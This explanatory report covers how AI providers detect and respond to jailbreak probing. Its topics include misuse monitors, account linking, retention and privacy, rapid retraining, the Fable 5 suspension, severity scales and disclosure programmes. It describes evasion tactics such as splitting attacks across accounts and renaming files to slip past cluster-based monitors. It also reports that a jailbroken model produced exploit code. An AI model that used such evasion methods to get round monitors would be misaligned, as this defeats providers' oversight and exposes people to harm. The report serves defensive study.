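| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | What the monitor compares | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Conversations across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Conversations across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helps, but these error rates are too high for automatic blocking on a large service. At 1.47%, a million ordinary conversations would produce 14,700 wrongful refusals. Anthropic's latest classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in a million. Real attacks are probably also much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the researchers report that the monitor's advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows. The traffic was simulated, and an attack counted as caught if the monitor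 refused any one of its harmful requests, even a late one. A monitor like this may be more useful for selecting accounts for human review.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, knowing exactly how it worked. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters, so the final version checks a group of related clusters. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts more often as related attempts accumulated in other sessions, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt even after switching accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces can still complete part of a task.

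A monitor may also flag misuse at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether a monitor's first flag fell between an agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. The paper's proposed monitors distinguished harmful transcripts of split-up tasks from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor tested was poor at placing its first flag within that period. The evaluation also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is reasonable for comparing monitors but would overwhelm a busy service.

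### Why account limits alone are weak

AISI's search needed slightly more than 600,000 queries. A provider would quickly notice that many from one account, but spread over 20,000 accounts they come to about 30 each, which a curious student might send in an evening. The copying campaigns described earlier show that resellers can run networks of this size.

Software that can rotate between accounts is also easy to find. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI services into unofficial APIs. Of the 1,588 routes to a model in these projects, 304 (19.1%) could choose or rotate between accounts. People use these projects to get free answers rather than to probe safeguards, but rotation would spread probing just as well. Of 62 services with available terms, 35 restricted the use of multiple accounts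 or repeated claims on free allowances. Such terms entitle a provider to close the accounts once it has found them.

Counting flags per account works better against this spreading than limiting traffic does. Suppose the guard flags a third of the 600,000 queries. Each of the 20,000 accounts then collects about ten flags from 30 requests, while an innocent account would average 0.03 from the same number. To stay at two flags per account, the attacker would need 100,000 accounts. Copying the model is harder to detect this way, because most copying requests look like ordinary work and may draw no flags.

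### Linking accounts to one operator

A provider can look for accounts with similarities that are rare among unrelated users. Anthropic says that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It found Moonshot's accounts harder to recognise as one operation because they were of several types. Similar prompts can also connect accounts. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, which is innocuous alone but suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Social networks and review sites face a similar problem, and *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes software that finds groups of accounts posting at the same times in similar language.

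Most of these signals have innocent explanations. An office or university may send all its traffic from one network address, a company may pay for many accounts with one card, and strangers who use the same app send the same instructions. Identity documents can also mislead, because a fraudster can buy stolen ones.

Several weak signals can still make a strong case. Suppose the odds are 1 to 100,000 that two accounts chosen at random have the same operator. Suppose also that accounts with one operator are 100 times as likely as strangers' accounts to share an address, 1,000 times as likely to share a card and 50 times as likely to send the same unusual prompt. If two accounts share all three, the odds become:

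`(1 / 100,000) × 100 × 1,000 × 50 = 50 to 1`

Multiplying is valid only if the signals are independent. Students on one course may share a network, an exercise and the university's card, so a provider using the same calculation could mistake the whole class for one attacker.

### Sharing evidence between providers

An attacker can also split the probing between companies, so no single provider sees the whole pattern. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks, likely attackers and technical indicators of attacks among its examples. A company that has linked a payment card or network address to probing could then warn the others.

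Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect unauthorised copying. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) called this a strong first step but argued that further sharing would need more explicit government oversight. Sharing could also spread mistakes, so a researcher whom one company wrongly lists as an attacker might lose access to several services.

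### Choosing a response

| Response | Effect on a prober | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slows the search | Restricts honest customers with sudden bursts of traffic |
| Delayed review by a person | Allows a considered decision, but the search continues meanwhile | Exposes private text to a reviewer |
| Less informative refusal | Each failed attempt teaches less | Customers can't tell why a request failed |
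| Identity check | Makes replacement accounts more expensive | Excludes people who lack documents or need anonymity |
| Ban | Ends access through that account | A mistake can shut down a customer's product |

Rate limits depend heavily on identity checks and account linking. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day per account, AISI's 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers would take 660 days from one account but 33 days from 20. Identity checks make those 20 accounts harder to get, and linking them lets the provider apply one limit to the whole group.

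The response should also depend on the strength of the evidence. A temporary limit does little damage if the suspicion is wrong, so a handful of flags can justify one. A ban needs more, such as repeated flags across linked accounts and a person's review. Waiting for that review is often acceptable with probing, because finding a successful attack takes many attempts. Waiting is much riskier once the model has begun to give a dangerous answer, because the provider can't take it back.

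Security researchers suffer most from these measures because their work looks like an attack. AISI's test accounts were exempt from bans, but it says that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. An independent researcher might therefore lose their account before finding the weakness. Providers can register researchers and exempt their test accounts, but researchers then need permission from the company whose safeguards they are testing, and an attacker may pose as a researcher to get the exemption.

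### The conflict with privacy

How much a provider has to store depends on the method. Counting flags requires only the account, the time and the guard's verdict. Finding near-duplicates also requires some representation of each request. For a model or a person to read related requests together, the provider or the customer must keep the text itself. Some customers' contracts forbid the provider to keep it, and storing it exposes all honest customers to the risk that someone will steal their conversations.

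Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page current in late November 2026, confirms the 30-day retention that the longform.social post reported. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days for Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, on every cloud that offers these models. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Automated systems check the stored text by default. Anthropic then deletes the prompts and answers automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Other Claude models keep their existing terms, so qualifying customers can still use them without retention.

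OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts and replies. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have their text left out. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had promised to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models, whereas Anthropic had made 30-day retention compulsory for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

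OpenAI's existing safeguards for customers with zero data retention check each exchange separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced an addition, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related exchanges. The text stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, which it can use to decide on enforcement. OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text, but that may be the text the customer wanted to keep private.

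Anthropic soon announced something similar in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the text. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, many in regulated industries, and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

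In the meantime, a temporary exemption lets eligible customers use Fable without retention for their own internal applications. The November policy still makes 30 days' retention the default, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* treated the exemption as a reversal. Anthropic's classifiers continue to check exempt customers' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic can't later compare text it hasn't kept.

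Sending flags to the customer suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a stolen key. It would be little use if the customer were doing the probing, which is presumably why eligibility matters. Separate storage could also make it harder to recognise an attack spread over several customers. Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts", but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the software can compare requests from different companies.

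### Evidence from live services

Most public information about how well providers detect probing comes from the providers themselves. Anthropic says it has classifiers for copying patterns, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools that find coordinated accounts, but it reports no detection or false-positive rate for any of them in its February post. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, which suggests that the tools can work. But it doesn't say how many of the campaign's millions of exchanges had taken place by then.

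The announcements of the two new monitoring systems contain no error rates either. AISI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against its automated search, but doesn't say how well they work. Its own experiment couldn't test enforcement against accounts because its accounts were exempt from bans. In a fair test, outsiders would probe the service from ordinary accounts with the company's permission, and the staff who enforce its rules wouldn't know which accounts these were.

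## What can a provider do once a new adversarial statement is found?

A provider may learn of a new adversarial statement from its own monitoring, a researcher or a public post. It then has to stop the attack without blocking too many honest customers, usually while the service keeps running.

### The repair sequence

A careful repair takes nine steps, although an urgent case may change their order.

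1. Staff receive the report. Outsiders need an address they can find, and somebody has to read what arrives. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.
2. They reproduce the attack. Because models pick their words partly at random, one failed attempt proves little. If a jailbreak works once in ten tries, a team that tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing nothing. It needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of seeing the jailbreak work.
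3. They judge how serious it is, which decides how fast the remaining steps have to go.
4. They limit access if necessary. The provider can make a guard stricter, pass risky requests to a weaker model, switch off a feature or suspend the model.
5. They collect variants of the statement, such as paraphrases, translations and versions aimed at other questions.
6. They retrain a guard or the model itself. A guard is smaller, so retraining it is quicker and leaves the model's ordinary answers alone. Distractors usually call for retraining the model, because they contain nothing forbidden for a guard to notice.
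7. They test the result on variants that they kept out of the training, and on harmless requests about the same subject.
8. They release the repair, ideally to a small share of traffic first.
9. They monitor the service for new versions of the attack and for complaints from customers.

### Learning from a few examples

Collecting variants by hand takes time, and the attack may keep working meanwhile. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a provider could manage with a single example of each kind of jailbreak. They used a language model to write many more attacks in the style of each example, which they called proliferation, and compared five defences that used these attacks. The best defence, a guard on requests retrained on the new attacks, cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240 and that of less similar ones by more than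 15.

If a jailbreak had worked 48% of the time, these reductions would leave it working at most 0.2% or 3.2% of the time. The second figure is the better guide to what happens after a repair, because attackers who find a statement blocked will change it. Neither figure covers new kinds of attack.

Later experiments with other methods, described above, had weaker results. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues made only a modest gain by retraining a guard on split-up questions, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues almost always succeeded against models trained on examples of attacks. Fast retraining can therefore deal with a reported attack and its close variants, but the provider should expect to have to retrain again.

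The provider also needs enough test cases to know whether the repair worked. A retrained guard that stops all 300 independent variants in a test could still plausibly miss 1% of variants in use.

### Blocking a statement and removing the weakness

If a tester reports the sentence about Jeff Dean that misleads the sports model, the provider could stop that attack within minutes by discarding any passage that contains the exact sentence. But the attacker could then use another name, because similar sentences would still mislead the model. Training the model on many such sentences would protect against more of these attacks, though in the earlier experiments the protection carried over only partly to new kinds of distractor.

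Engineers can remove the cause of some weaknesses. Anthropic did this when it replaced its separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads both together.

A provider should not expect to remove every weakness. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Repairs are still worthwhile, because the proof doesn't show that anyone can easily find a prompt that succeeds or do much harm with it.

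### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on both models on Friday, 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as requests arrived, so it suspended both models for everyone.

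Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic worked on the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many cases it tested. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

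The repair also made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how often this happens. It had already given Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than any earlier model, so the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. The Resilient Cyber article describes how its author triggered the safeguards while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, and the service moved him to Opus 4.8.

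The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its own account.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company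 and the administration.

### The dispute over the suspension

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only allowed routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

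If these tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report were of little value to an attacker. But the government also had to consider what else the technique might extract. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If the bypass had made those abilities available in Fable 5, any customer could have used them. After two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, Anthropic says the bypass did not do this, but officials did not have that review on 12 June.

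Their order was still a blunt response to one report, and it cut off people who used the models to defend their systems. On 15 June, Infosecurity Magazine reported that cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban (story linked in Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

The technology news site Techzine criticised both sides. It called the bypass trivial and the American response disproportionate, though it admitted knowing little about the details. It also accused Anthropic of fuelling the fears that led to the ban and then trying to write safety rules for the whole industry to its own advantage.

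Evidence from after the return is mildly reassuring. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol within the limits of its tests. FAR.AI estimates that finding one, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. But such tests can miss a great deal. AISI had reportedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity, though it had far more access than an ordinary customer.

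In September, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, only one case, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. But the report covered only selected cases up to August, and Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute arose partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious the bypass was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

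- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist. The top score is 4, for results at the level of a human expert or a large boost to experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to carry out an attack.
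- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0.

The total gives one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick repair exists, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is 0, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

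Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In this hypothetical case, a jailbreak gets a model to find only this flaw and works on the first try, and the person who discovered the jailbreak tells only the provider.

| Axis | Just before the flaw became public | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because no other tool can find the flaw | 0, because every scanner detects it |
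| Breadth | 0, because it works on one vulnerability | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | High, because it takes little effort | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0, because the reporter keeps it secret | Not scored |
| Result | A level based on the total, which assessors may raise because so much software has the flaw | CJS-0 |

The model's output is the same in both columns. Before the flaw became public, that output would have given an attacker a way into systems that nobody knew to protect, but now it only repeats what a free scanner can find. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes further examples, in which a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4 and a textbook attack on a database is rated CJS-0.

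Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools helps a provider decide what to repair first, but it also lets one company's weak safeguards lower the score of another company's jailbreak. If three providers leave the same dangerous ability unguarded, each can point to the other two and claim that its own jailbreak adds nothing. This matters less when the comparison is with a model whose weights are public, because nobody can withdraw that model. The bypass that took Fable 5 offline would probably be at or near the bottom of Anthropic's own scale, by Anthropic's account of its tests.

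0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older formula, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, that includes no such comparison. The formula scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 by the share of vendors, models and subjects it affects and by how dangerous the output is. A technique that works on models from all five vendors tested gets 2 points more for vendor share than one that works on a single vendor's models.

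Resilient Cyber points out that a severity score also needs context. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The article cites research showing that choosing which software flaws to fix by their CVSS score alone, the usual measure of severity, was no better than choosing at random. It also argues that an independent body should own the scale, since companies would otherwise be grading flaws in their own products.

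In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a similar framework. It scores four factors from 0 to 3, and capability gain limits how far the others can move the final rating, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum advises against relying on it yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December. OpenAI was missing from Anthropic's list of partners in July but belongs to the Forum, so the new version has wider backing, though it still comes from an industry body.

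Both scales cover only cybersecurity. A distractor that makes the sports model name the wrong quarterback doesn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack, so a provider needs a different measure, such as how many users got a wrong answer and what they used the answer for.

### Bounties, confidential reports and publication

Someone who discovers a jailbreak can report it privately to the provider or make it public. Many private channels are bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks of its classifiers pays more when the jailbreak gets more detailed and accurate answers from the model, as judged by an internal rubric. Anthropic has also offered a bounty on classifiers it had not yet deployed, which let it fix flaws before any customer could exploit them.

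*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compares the existing programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic run paid bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but applicants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel with much looser terms for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

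| | Bounty with an NDA | Open channel for Fable 5 | Immediate publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part? | Accepted applicants | Anyone | Anyone |
| Does the provider pay? | Yes, for reports it accepts | No | No |
| Who can learn the method before the repair? | The provider | The provider, and other affected companies if the finder tells them | Everyone, including attackers |
| Can the finder publish it later? | Only with the provider's consent | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | It is already public |

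Immediate publication puts pressure on a slow provider and warns the public, but it gives attackers a working method until the repair is ready. It also gives the jailbreak the highest discoverability rating on Anthropic's scale. Secrecy avoids these problems, but outsiders then can't easily tell whether the provider has repaired anything. The nondisclosure terms of Anthropic's bounty cover even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the NDAs don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

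Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this claim for close variants of the examples, but Google's view fits deeper weaknesses better.

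The two authors propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them and warn every affected company at once. The finder could publish after a fixed period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at a US software institute, has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. Both authors have a professional interest in the question, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But a fixed period answers the main objection to each extreme, because it gives the provider time to repair the flaw and prevents it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

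### Where a repair doesn't reach

When a provider replaces a guard on its own servers, every customer's next request goes through the new one, and customers don't have to install anything. Delays are possible if several companies run the model. For example, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services before restoring it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

The repair only affects machines that the provider controls. People who have downloaded published weights can ignore a safer version, and a company that has distilled the model keeps its copy unchanged. Other providers' models may have the same weakness until those providers fix them.

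The provider also can't recall answers that users have already saved. Anyone who obtained exploit code from Fable 5 before 12 June still has it. The owner of the vulnerable software can make that code useless by fixing the flaw, but first has to know about it. If the provider has kept the text of the model's answers, it should therefore check what the model produced after a successful jailbreak and warn the people at risk. This doesn't work for answers that no fix can make useless, such as instructions for a chemical weapon.
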